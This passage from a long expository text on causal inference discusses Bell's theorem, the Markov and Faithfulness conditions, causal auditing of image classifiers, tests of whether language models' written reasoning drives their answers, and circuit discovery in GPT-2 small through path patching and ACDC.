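The most serious counterexample comes from quantum physics. A source emits two photons in an entangled state, meaning the pair has a joint state that can't be divided into a separate state for each photon. One photon travels to a polarizer on the left and the other to one on the right. Each photon either passes or is absorbed. For one common entangled state, quantum theory predicts that the photons will both pass or both be absorbed with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two polarizers. If the angles are equal,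 the two results always match. If the angles differ by 60° or 120°, they match a quarter of the time.

The obvious graph has an arrow from the source to each result, an arrow from each polarizer's angle to the result on its own side, and no others. A short argument in the spirit of John Bell's 1964 theorem shows that the full state of the source, including anything physicists haven't discovered, can't screen off the two results from each other.

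1. With equal angles the results always match. Two independent results can always match only if each of them is certain. So the state of the source must already settle what each photon would do at any angle, and it must settle it in the same way for both.
2. Consider the angles 0°, 60° and 120°. The source has settled "pass" or "absorbed" for each of them. With three angles and only two possible results, at least two of the angles must have the same result.
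3. So whatever the state of the source, at least one of the three pairs of different angles gives matching results. If experimenters choose the angles independently of the source, the probabilities of a match for the three pairs must add up to at least 1.
4. Quantum theory gives a quarter for each pair, which adds up to three quarters.

Experiments by Alain Aspect and his colleagues in the early 1980s supported quantum theory. Papineau (2025) explains in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that drawing an arrow from one result to the other isn't an easy solution, because the measurements can be so far apart and so close in time that an influence between them would have to travel faster than light.

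In 2015 the physicists Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens showed that every classical causal graph that reproduces the Bell correlations needs fine-tuning, including graphs in which the source influences the experimenters' choice of angles. Fine-tuning means that the strengths of the influences must be chosen so that some effect disappears exactly. For example, an arrow from the left angle to the right result would normally let someone send a message by turning the left polarizer. But the photon on the right passes half the time whatever the angle on the left, so the strengths must be chosen so that the arrow has no effect on that rate.

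All such graphs therefore violate the Faithfulness Condition, as did the graph for the contraceptive pill when the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancelled. But a small change in either effect would have ended that cancellation. With entangled photons, the influence has to stay hidden at every combination of angles, which is much harder to accept as a coincidence.

Hausman and Woodward suggest that the two results may be a single event, because nobody can intervene on one without acting on both. The graph would then need only one variable for them, leaving no correlation to explain. This is unconvincing because the results occur at different detectors, which may be many kilometres apart, and on the standard account each photon has its own state once the measurement has broken the entanglement. Merging the variables also hides the correlation that Bell's theorem is about.

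Other physicists have kept the simple graph but changed what its nodes and arrows stand for. In a quantum causal model, the nodes are quantum systems instead of ordinary variables, and quantum operations replace conditional probabilities. John-Mark Allen, Jonathan Barrett and colleagues published a quantum version of Reichenbach's common-cause principle in 2017. In such a model, the source can explain the Bell correlations without fine-tuning or an arrow between the two sides. But conditioning on the common cause no longer means learning its value, because a quantum system doesn't have a definite value for every possible measurement. Quantum causal models therefore replace the ordinary Causal Markov Condition in this domain.

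The failure has little effect on medicine or economics. Papineau points out that these correlations appear only under carefully controlled conditions. Normally, entangled particles interact with many other things before anyone measures them, and the chance outcomes are then generally independent.

### Bread prices, blood pressure and helium

Other supposed counterexamples are easier to explain. The best known comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for two centuries, so bread tends to be more expensive in years when the water is higher. Neither causes the other, and they need not have a common cause.

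Suppose that each year one coin decides whether the water rises by 1 or 3 millimetres, and another decides whether the price of bread rises by 1 or 3 pence. After 200 years the correlation between water level and price will almost certainly be above 0.99, although the coins are independent. The yearly changes will be roughly uncorrelated. Each year's level and price include all the earlier rises, so the 200 pairs aren't separate draws from the same distribution. If we draw a graph with a separate variable for each year's water level and each year's price, the condition implies only that the water level in 1950, for example, would be independent of the price in 1950 if we could rerun history many times. This is true because the coins are independent. The condition therefore only appears to fail, and researchers can often avoid the problem by comparing changes instead of levels.

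Selection can also produce correlations without a causal link. In Papineau's example, anxiety and weight are independent of each other but both raise blood pressure, which makes blood pressure a collider. Recruiting only patients with a given blood pressure conditions on it, so the anxious patients in the study will tend to weigh less. The Causal Markov Condition hasn't failed, but a researcher can't tell this from the study's data on anxiety and weight alone. She needs to know how people were selected, because including every common cause in the graph isn't enough.

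Finally, variables can be correlated because they overlap in meaning. A physicist might record whether a radium atom emits an alpha particle and whether it emits a helium nucleus. Her records would look like the factory's, with two uncertain events that always occur together. But an alpha particle is a helium nucleus, so she has recorded one event twice. Overlap is often partial. Total cholesterol includes LDL cholesterol, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. Woodward's remedy is to allow only variables that could in principle be set to any combination of values. Nobody can have an LDL level of 200 and a total of 150, so these two don't belong in the same causal graph.

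### Papineau's account of why causal inference works

Papineau wants to explain why we can infer causes from correlations. Instead of the Causal Markov Condition, he uses what he calls Reichenbach's Principle, which extends Reichenbach's common-cause principle. It says that if a set of variables Z doesn't screen off the correlation between two variables, those two must have a causal link that doesn't run through Z.

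In earlier work Papineau had argued that causal order simply is the pattern in a rich enough set of correlations. He now rejects this, mainly because effects can cancel and leave a cause uncorrelated with its effect. His new proposal is that X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws whose outside influences are independent of one another. For hypertension H, weight W and anxiety A, a simple version of the laws would be

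- W = U₁
- A = U₂
- H = W + A + U₃

Algebraically, we could also rearrange the last line to get W = H − A − U₃ and treat weight as an effect of hypertension. The outside influence on hypertension would then be U₁ + U₂ + U₃, and that on weight would be −(U₂ + U₃). These share terms, so they aren't independent. Papineau thinks this asymmetry is what makes weight the cause and hypertension the effect.

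Reichenbach's Principle then follows by the same mathematics as Pearl and Verma's theorem, which also assumes independent outside influences. Papineau, however, makes this independence part of what causation is.

Papineau can then explain the exceptions. The equations for bread prices link one year to the next, not two features of the same year. Restricting a study to people with a given blood pressure makes the outside influences on weight and anxiety depend on each other. The results of measuring entangled particles aren't determined by anything, so they can be correlated even when everything that leads up to them is independent. The chemical factory, which Papineau doesn't discuss, would be an exception for the same reason if its process were truly random. By contrast, he regards the Faithfulness Condition as a good rule of thumb that the nature of causation doesn't guarantee.

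Papineau looks to thermodynamics to explain why independent outside influences are so common. Physicists explain why thermodynamic processes run in one direction by assuming deterministic laws and independent microscopic starting conditions. He concludes that causation depends on large-scale structure and disappears in a purely microscopic description.

The account is weakest on the direction of causation. For any set of probabilities and any order of the variables, we can write equations with independent outside influences, just as we can draw a complete graph in any order. We could put hypertension first and make weight and anxiety its effects if we add an arrow between weight and anxiety. Papineau accepts that such systems exist, but replies that some aren't genuine laws, some no longer hold once further variables are added, and others don't clearly separate large-scale from microscopic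 quantities. He leaves the details to a forthcoming book.

Adding variables does help. Suppose salt intake is correlated with hypertension but not with weight. If hypertension affected weight, we would expect salt intake to be correlated with weight too. But the reversed equations can still fit the data if the effects happen to cancel exactly. To rule them out, Papineau has to explain why a system with such a cancellation isn't lawlike, even though he allows that real causes can sometimes cancel.

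## Image classifiers: a causal graph of a model seen from outside

A company that trains an image classifier has every equation in it but may keep them secret, so an outside auditor sees only images and predictions. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose treating the classifier much as biologists treated the T cell, whose mechanisms nobody fully knows. They propose recording some variables, testing them for independencies and learning a causal graph. The variables are the model's output and properties of the images that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. Following Woodward, they count a property as explaining the output if intervening on it would change the output's probabilities.

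### Triangles that make no difference

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on simulated black-and-white images containing combinations of circles, triangles, vertical bars and horizontal bars. A yes-or-no label, which the classifier has to predict, makes both kinds of bar more likely. Vertical bars also make horizontal bars more likely, and circles and horizontal bars each make triangles more likely.

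The classifier is a neural network that detects the four shapes, followed by a logistic regression that turns the detections into a prediction. The regression gives horizontal bars a weight of 1.56 and vertical bars 1.28, but circles and triangles less than 0.1 each. With these weights, the output is "yes" exactly when the network detects both bars, whether or not it also detects a triangle. But triangles often appear alongside horizontal bars, so under the simulation's probabilities the output is "yes" for about 62 per cent of images with a triangle and 22 per cent of those without. Any measure of importance based on correlation would therefore rate triangles as important.

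Suppose the auditor doesn't think of horizontal bars and records only the other three shapes. Vertical bars don't screen off triangles from the output, because the unrecorded horizontal bars still link triangles and the output. The PC algorithm assumes that every common cause has been recorded, so it would have to draw an arrow between the two, and either direction would be wrong.

The circles let us avoid this mistake. About 53 per cent of images with a circle contain a triangle, compared with 30 per cent of those without. If triangles affected the output, we would expect circles to be correlated with it too. But the output is "yes" for 36 per cent of images whether or not there is a circle. Under the Faithfulness Condition, triangles therefore don't cause the output. The output can't cause triangles either, because the image exists first, so the two must share a hidden common cause. Sani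 and colleagues got this result using the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, which also correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause.

### From labelled images to a graph

The method assumes that the true label (such as whether a patient has pneumonia) influences the properties, the properties and some noise determine the pixels, and the classifier computes its output from the pixels. Properties may cause one another. By Pearl and Verma's theorem, the Causal Markov Condition holds for the whole graph if the outside influences are independent.

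Sani and colleagues leave the pixels out of the graph they learn. Changing one pixel rarely matters, and "pixel 40,112" is not much of an explanation. The pixels together also fix the output, so they would screen it off from every property. But the learned graph leaves out the true label and any properties the auditor didn't think of as well, so hidden common causes are likely. The procedure is as follows:

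1. Choose the properties and label every image with them.
2. Record the classifier's output for every image.
3. Run FCI on the properties and the output, specifying in advance that the output doesn't cause any property.
4. Repeat the search on random resamples of the data and count how often each edge appears.

FCI removes edges much as the PC algorithm does, then works out what the remaining dependencies imply about each end of each edge. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which summarises a Markov equivalence class of graphs that may include hidden common causes. As *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) explains, an edge ends in an arrowhead or a plain tail if every graph in the class has that mark there, and in a circle if the mark varies.

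| Edge | What it allows the auditor to conclude |
|---|---|
| Property → Output | The property is a cause of the output. |
| Property o→ Output | The property may be a cause, or a hidden common cause may explain the link. |
| Property ↔ Output | The property is not a cause. The two share a hidden common cause. |
| No edge | Some set of recorded properties (possibly empty) screens off the two, so any effect runs through other recorded properties. |

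An arrow here means less than in an ordinary causal graph, because the influence may pass through unrecorded variables and a hidden common cause may add to the correlation. A double-headed arrow doesn't identify the missing cause. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) makes this point about methods that detect confounding in general. In the simulation, the auditor would learn that a missing cause links triangles to the output, but would still have to work out that the cause is a horizontal bar.

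FCI must use other properties to draw a definite arrow. Suppose the output depended only on triangles, with some noise. Circles and vertical bars would then be correlated with the output, but triangles would screen them off from it. Circles and vertical bars are independent of each other, and both are correlated with triangles, so FCI could infer that triangles cause neither of them. The remaining explanation is that triangles cause the output.

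### Birds and chest X-rays

The first experiment on real images used photographs of birds labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Sani and colleagues grouped the species into nine classes, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers, and kept 3,538 images. They trained a neural network to predict the class, and it was 87 per cent accurate on test images. They then merged the attributes into 26 properties and ran FCI on 50 resamples. The possible causes of the network's output that appeared most consistently across the resamples were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. Wing colour and tail pattern didn't seem to matter.

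The result for colour is weak evidence. Sixteen of the 26 properties are colours of different body parts, and some of these overlap, such as the colours of the back and the upperparts. If one colour largely determines another, conditioning on either can hide the other's effect. The merging also put blue, yellow and red into a single category, so a network that relied on the difference between blue and yellow wings could appear not to use wing colour.

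The second experiment used 240 chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia. The network reached 75 per cent accuracy on 55 test images. Sani and colleagues used seven findings from radiologists' reports as the properties and ran FCI on 100 resamples. Three findings were stable possible causes of the output: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Their edges to the output were sometimes definite arrows and sometimes began with a circle. A mass or nodule in the lung didn't seem to affect the output. Sani and colleagues find the results reassuring because the three stable findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

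But the way they chose the images weakens this conclusion. The 120 comparison images came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every recorded finding occurs in a pneumonia image. A network that recognised pneumonia images in some other way, such as by a mark left by a particular scanner, would also have an output correlated with the findings. An edge that begins with a circle, unlike a definite arrow, allows for this. When the properties affect which images enter the sample, the tail of a definite arrow can merely reflect that selection. Partial ancestral graphs can allow for this, but Sani and colleagues set the possibility aside.

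### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

Sani and colleagues also applied two popular feature-importance methods, LIME and SHAP, to the same networks. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights regions that count for or against the predicted class. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

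LIME and SHAP mostly highlighted the bird's body or large areas of lung. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted wing doesn't show which of them matters. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because FCI had labels for wing shape and wing pattern while LIME and SHAP had only pixels. One could instead calculate Shapley values for the labelled properties, and one version uses back-door adjustment to make them causal.

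Sani and colleagues show that this version can give the wrong value if a property is missing. In a simple case of their example, the output is Z₁Z₃ + Z₁ + Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₃ have a covariance of 0.5. For an image with an average value of Z₁, the correct Shapley value of Z₁ is −0.25. If Z₃ is missing, the calculation gives zero, although Z₁ affects the output. But for most other images the faulty value isn't zero, so an auditor who looked at many images would still notice Z₁. The triangles are a better argument for the causal method, because there a correlational measure would give the wrong answer across the whole dataset.

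### Can the auditor trust the graph?

The auditor has to name the right properties. If she leaves some out, FCI can still give correct results, but they may only rule properties out, for example by showing that triangles don't matter. Sani and colleagues accept this limitation and say the strength of the conclusions depends on the data and background knowledge. They looked for ways to extract properties automatically, but found that the available methods produced edited images or abstract numbers instead of labels people can understand. They conclude that human judgement may be indispensable for choosing the properties, and even desirable in an audit for bias.

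*Position* (2026), which argues that explaining AI is a causal problem, also separates finding the concepts from finding their relations. It warns that searches based on independence tests can be too slow to be practical. The pipeline in *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies candidate factors and annotates their values, then runs FCI on them together with a target variable. This could save the auditor some work, but the graph would still depend on accurate labels. If infiltration affects the output and the reports often miss it, the infiltration label won't fully screen off other findings, and one of them may look like a cause.

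The properties must also not overlap in meaning. If two labels always agree, the output is independent of each one given the other, so a search could remove the edges from both. Sani and colleagues assume that no property exactly determines another, and recommend selecting the properties in advance so that this holds.

They don't discuss the same problem when it arises between a property and the output. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" exactly when there is a triangle. Triangles then screen off circles from the output, but the output also screens off circles from triangles. A search that acted on both independencies would lose the connection between circles and triangles, which it needs to find the direction of the effect. Background knowledge that the output comes last can prevent this, because the search then never needs to condition on the output when testing whether two properties are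 independent.

The Faithfulness Condition is harder to defend. A developer might balance one effect of skin colour against another until a classifier's output no longer correlates with skin colour. Independence tests might then miss skin colour's effect on the output, as with the thermostat. A further difficulty is that no test of conditional independence is valid for all kinds of data, according to a proof Buijsman cites in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*.

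Buijsman also stresses that a graph of a model's dependencies isn't a graph of the world. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. An arrow from asthma to lower predicted risk would be correct for the model, but a doctor who took it to be about the disease might give asthma patients too little care.

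The opposite confusion is to learn a graph of the world and use it to explain a model. In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) ran FCI on records of 891 Titanic passengers and found that sex directly influenced survival. SHAP and a decision tree also ranked sex as important. But FCI was run on data about who actually survived, not on a model's predictions. The graph would be the same for a model that ignored sex, so it can't show why any particular model makes its predictions. Salgado and colleagues call their results plausible hypotheses, and plan to measure how well these explanations reflect model behaviour.

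### Editing the image instead

An auditor who can query the classifier may not need to learn a graph from correlations, because she can change one property of an image and see whether the output changes. Sani and colleagues describe two such cases. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues compared photographs of skin lesions with and without violet markings and found that the markings affected how likely a commercial classifier was to label a lesion as cancer. In 2020 users of Google's image-labelling service found that it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. When someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label became "monocular".

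A successful edit is better evidence than an arrow from FCI because it doesn't rely on the Faithfulness Condition. But the auditor must be able to submit new images and change one property without changing others, whereas FCI needs only stored predictions and labels. It is hard, for example, to remove the fluid from a chest X-ray without leaving traces that the classifier might respond to. *OCCAM* (2026) automates the approach by removing one concept at a time from an image and recording the change in the classifier's scores, so its results depend on how cleanly it removes each concept.

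The two methods can also disagree because they concern different interventions. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), concepts affect the classifier only through the image. How the classifier gets from image to output is known in principle, but how the concepts produce the image may not be. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds a causal graph over the concepts and assumes this graph instead of learning it. On such a graph, changing one concept can change others before the image is produced.

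In the shapes example, the result depends on where we intervene. If we draw a vertical bar on every finished image, the classifier outputs "yes" whenever the image already has a horizontal bar, which is about 42 per cent of the time. If we instead force a vertical bar at the start of the process that generates the images, horizontal bars become more common too, and the classifier outputs "yes" about 72 per cent of the time. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier responds to should edit the finished image. To learn how treating a patient's effusion would change the prediction, a doctor needs to intervene on the process that produces the image, because treatment may change other findings as well.

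### Graphs of language models

Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, so researchers who draw causal graphs of language models often intervene directly. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied whether the reasoning a model writes out affects its answer. Their variables are the instruction, the written steps and the answer, plus a longer "thinking" stage in models trained for reasoning. They replaced the thinking or the steps with random reasoning, or added a wrong hint to the instruction. If accuracy fell significantly, they drew an arrow from the variable they had changed to the answer.

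| Accuracy | GPT-4, multiplication | GPT-4, addition | DeepSeek-R1, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.6% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Random thinking | – | – | 98.8% |
| Random steps | 4.0% | 99.4% | 65.2% |
| Wrong hint | 84.8% | 82.6% | 98.2% |
| Arrow to the answer from | Steps | Instruction | Steps |

In addition, GPT-4's written steps had almost no effect on its answers, so reading them wouldn't explain how it got those answers. Fu and colleagues consider a graph ideal if it has an arrow to the answer from the reasoning but not from the instruction. Across 30 combinations of model and task, they found this pattern in 30 per cent of cases for ordinary language models. For five reasoning models, the figure was 63 per cent.

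A missing arrow in these graphs may only mean that the test was too small. Random steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 5 points on 204 logic problems, which wasn't statistically significant, while a drop of under 2 points for DeepSeek-R1 on 500 addition problems was significant. A missing arrow from the instruction means only that a wrong hint made no detectable difference. The answer must still depend on the instruction, because the instruction contains the question.

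*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses controlled changes to inputs to find attributes that influence a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning. These attributes included gender, race, and how formally someone wrote. According to the paper, some of these effects may come from confounders that the changes didn't fully isolate. For example, a more formal text may also be longer.

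Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that reconstruct causal graphs from execution logs to separate the original cause of a failure from its later symptoms. Logs record only what happened, so two errors may look like cause and effect when both came from the same unclear instruction. *DCFA* (2026) builds a graph of how agents depend on one another and has a language model estimate whether correcting one interaction would have changed the outcome. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes a single step and reruns everything after it, which repaired a substantial fraction of failed runs. Rerunning is the stronger test, but it may not be possible if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

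## Predicting a name in GPT-2: the network as its own causal graph

An auditor without access to the inside of an image classifier has to infer its causal graph from its predictions, but someone who has the network itself doesn't need to. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Every number it computes follows from a known equation, and anyone who downloads the model can change any of these numbers and rerun the rest of the computation. The network therefore comes with its own causal graph, in which the components are nodes and the connections are arrows.

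Nobody can read a graph of this size. Even a coarse version with about 150 components has around 32,000 arrows. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small part of the graph that they claim produces a given behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token and its position, and each of the model's 12 layers adds its output to it.

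Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head at the last token computes a query, compares it with a key at each earlier token, and copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. An MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, then processes the result. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

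Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs. Every head therefore has a direct arrow to every component in later layers and to the logits. An arrow into a head can go to its query, key or value, which further increases the number of arrows.

### Does the Causal Markov Condition hold?

The condition holds trivially if we treat the whole input text as one node, because each activation's parents determine it exactly, as the lever determined the position of the toaster's rack. If each word had its own node, the condition would fail, because in the sentences studied here the last name always matches one of the two earlier names, although no word in the input causes another.

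GPT-2 violates the Faithfulness Condition because its activations are deterministic. The input fixes every activation, so any two activations are independent given the input. The condition rules out such independence when one activation feeds directly into the other.

Drawing a different graph doesn't generally help. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of numbers X, their average Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus independent noise. The list adds no information about Z once we know the average, and the average adds none once we know the list, because the list determines the average. Any graph whose d-separations imply both of these independencies also implies that Z is independent of X and Y altogether. But Z depends on the average, so no graph implies exactly the independencies that hold.

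Determinism can also break the Minimality Condition. Consider a network with three equations:

- A := X
- B := X
- Y := A or B

The input X is 0 or 1, and the graph has arrows from X to A and B and from both of these to Y. All four variables always have the same value. Once we know A, knowing B doesn't help us predict Y, so we could delete the arrow from B to Y and the graph would still satisfy the Causal Markov Condition. We could instead delete the arrow from A to Y, but we couldn't delete both arrows. As with the gas grill, we can't tell from the data which arrows are real, because A and B never differ.

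An experiment can create that case. If we hold B at 0 and change A from 0 to 1, Y changes too, so A is a direct cause of Y. By the same reasoning, B is also a direct cause. But the most obvious experiment, disabling one component at a time, reveals neither cause. If X is 1 and we set only A to 0, Y stays at 1 because B is still 1. Setting only B to 0 doesn't change Y either, because A is still 1. Y falls to 0 only when we disable both.

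### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues propose replacing the graph with a factored space model, which is built from independent sources of randomness called factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. To condition on an event, we recompute the histories, grouping any factors that the event has made dependent on each other. For example, if we know that two coins landed the same way, the history of the first coin includes both coins.

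Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given it for every choice of probabilities for the factors. This extends the corresponding theorem about d-separation to variables that determine one another. In the toy network, X is the only factor. Once we know A, nothing is left to vary, so every history is empty. B and Y are then correctly classified as structurally independent given A, as are A and Y given B.

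The theory also defines an order in time: one variable comes strictly before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. But A, B and Y all have the same history in the toy network, so we can't use the model to show that A comes before Y, or to predict what would happen if we disabled A. The model would be more informative about a real network if we could divide the input into independent factors. In the name task, these might be the sentence pattern, the pair of names, the place and the object. An activation that recorded only the position of the repeated name would have the pattern in its history but not the names.

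Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural networks as a possible application but don't develop the idea, and their theory covers only variables with finitely many values. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* also suggests using factored space models to handle determinism in circuits. But research on circuits has so far relied mainly on interventions, which work whether or not a graph captures every independence.

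### Changing one activation, or one arrow

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also uses this task to study GPT-2 small, reports about 80 per cent accuracy, presumably because the right name must also beat every other word.

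A basic method for finding out what a component does is activation patching:

1. Run the model on an altered sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", and save the activation of one head.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace that head's activation with the saved one.
3. Let everything after the head recompute, and see how far the logit difference falls.

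This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and a much more precise one than adding an inhibitor to a T cell, because it changes exactly one component. But it measures the head's total effect along all paths, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the logits directly or through later heads.

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they keep every other attention head at its value from the original run and let only the logits respond to the saved activation. To measure its effect on a particular later head, they let only that head respond and then recompute everything after it. In effect, they intervene on one arrow instead of one node. (The direct route may still pass through MLPs, which they didn't treat as separate steps.)

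### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back. Using path patching, they found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of these heads raised the logit difference. At the last word, they attended strongly to "Mary" (average attention 0.59), and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover heads.

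Wang and colleagues next investigated why these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Four earlier heads strongly affected the Name Movers' queries, and patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John". These four heads attend to the second "John" and pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position matters more, and it comes from still earlier heads that detect the repetition. Changing the position signal in those heads' outputs had at least 88 per cent of the effect of changing it in the four later heads, while changing only the name had less than 8 per cent.

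The complete circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, and also signal the position |
| S-Inhibition | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
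| Name Mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Do the Name Movers' work if those are disabled |

Together, these heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. If so, the model should do worse when "Mary" is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure fell to 0.4 per cent, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result is still good evidence for the role of repetition, but weaker evidence about which heads detect it.

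The account of the MLPs is much less complete. Wang and colleagues left them all running and studied only the heads. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on computations that the circuit doesn't explain.

### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers ablate, or disable, everything outside it and run what remains. Ablating a component requires choosing a value to replace its activation. Wang and colleagues used each head's average activation over altered sentences with the same pattern and three unrelated names, which removes information about the names but keeps information about grammar. They scored the circuit in three ways, using M for the whole model, C for the circuit, F for the average logit difference, and \ for "without".

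- Circuit faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit.
- Minimality: for each component v, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K and v))| is large.

The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it keeps 87 per cent of the model's performance. But a circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. In the toy network, the circuit X → A → Y gives the right output for every input. To test its completeness, we disable A in both the circuit and the whole network. The circuit then outputs 0, but the network still outputs 1 when X is 1, so the circuit is missing part of the mechanism.

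Checking completeness fully is impractical, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues disabled random sets of heads or whole classes, the circuit and the model performed similarly to each other. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences between the two of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the strictest version of the test. Every component passed the minimality test, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent.

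A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour this circuit, although random knockouts easily show that it is incomplete. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a similar result in a toy experiment. Patching the subcircuit itself gave several subcircuits perfect scores, and only patching the rest of the network distinguished them. Even then, the scores didn't determine which connections the best subcircuit should include.

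Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with three strict statistical tests. First, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. Second, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be statistically independent of the whole model's. Third, removing any of the circuit's connections should have a larger effect than removing one from a random path added to the circuit. The name circuit failed all three. Two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers passed all three, and a circuit that continues repeated sequences passed two.

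The third result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every component matters, because Wang and colleagues first disable any heads that might compensate, whereas Shi and colleagues remove one connection and leave the rest of the circuit in place. A circuit that keeps 87 per cent of the performance can easily fail Shi and colleagues' first test, because a small but consistent gap is enough. They conclude that the circuits found in trained models are far from random parts of the network, but don't fit the ideal. For two of the circuits, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference.

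### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries removing each incoming arrow by replacing the activation it carries with one from an altered input. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, the arrow stays out; otherwise the algorithm puts it back.

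"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on several tasks with known circuits. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 arrows, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had described. But the algorithm didn't work reliably with every setting, and in one case the result depended on the order in which it tested the arrows.

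In the toy network, the result depends on the order in which ACDC tests the arrows. If it tests the arrow from A to Y first, it removes that arrow because B still produces the right output. It then has to keep the arrow from B. If it starts with the arrow from B, it keeps the arrow from A instead. Either result is faithful, but neither shows that the network has two routes.

The choice of ablation can matter just as much. In tests on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from altered inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. For the name task, Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. Replacing activations with their averages can also be unrealistic. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*,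 repeats an example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces.

Different ablations are different interventions, so they can have different effects without one being right and the others wrong. The same is true of different ways of removing fluid from an X-ray. A claim that a head belongs to a circuit is therefore incomplete without a description of the values that replaced the activations outside the circuit.

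ACDC is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. It is slow on large networks because it runs the model separately for each arrow it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all arrows with only one backward pass through the model, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Edge Pruning gives every arrow an adjustable weight and trains the weights to determine which arrows to keep. These methods are from 2023 and 2024, and later versions improve on both. But estimating each arrow's effect alone, however quickly, can still miss arrows that matter only in combination.

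### Heads that take over

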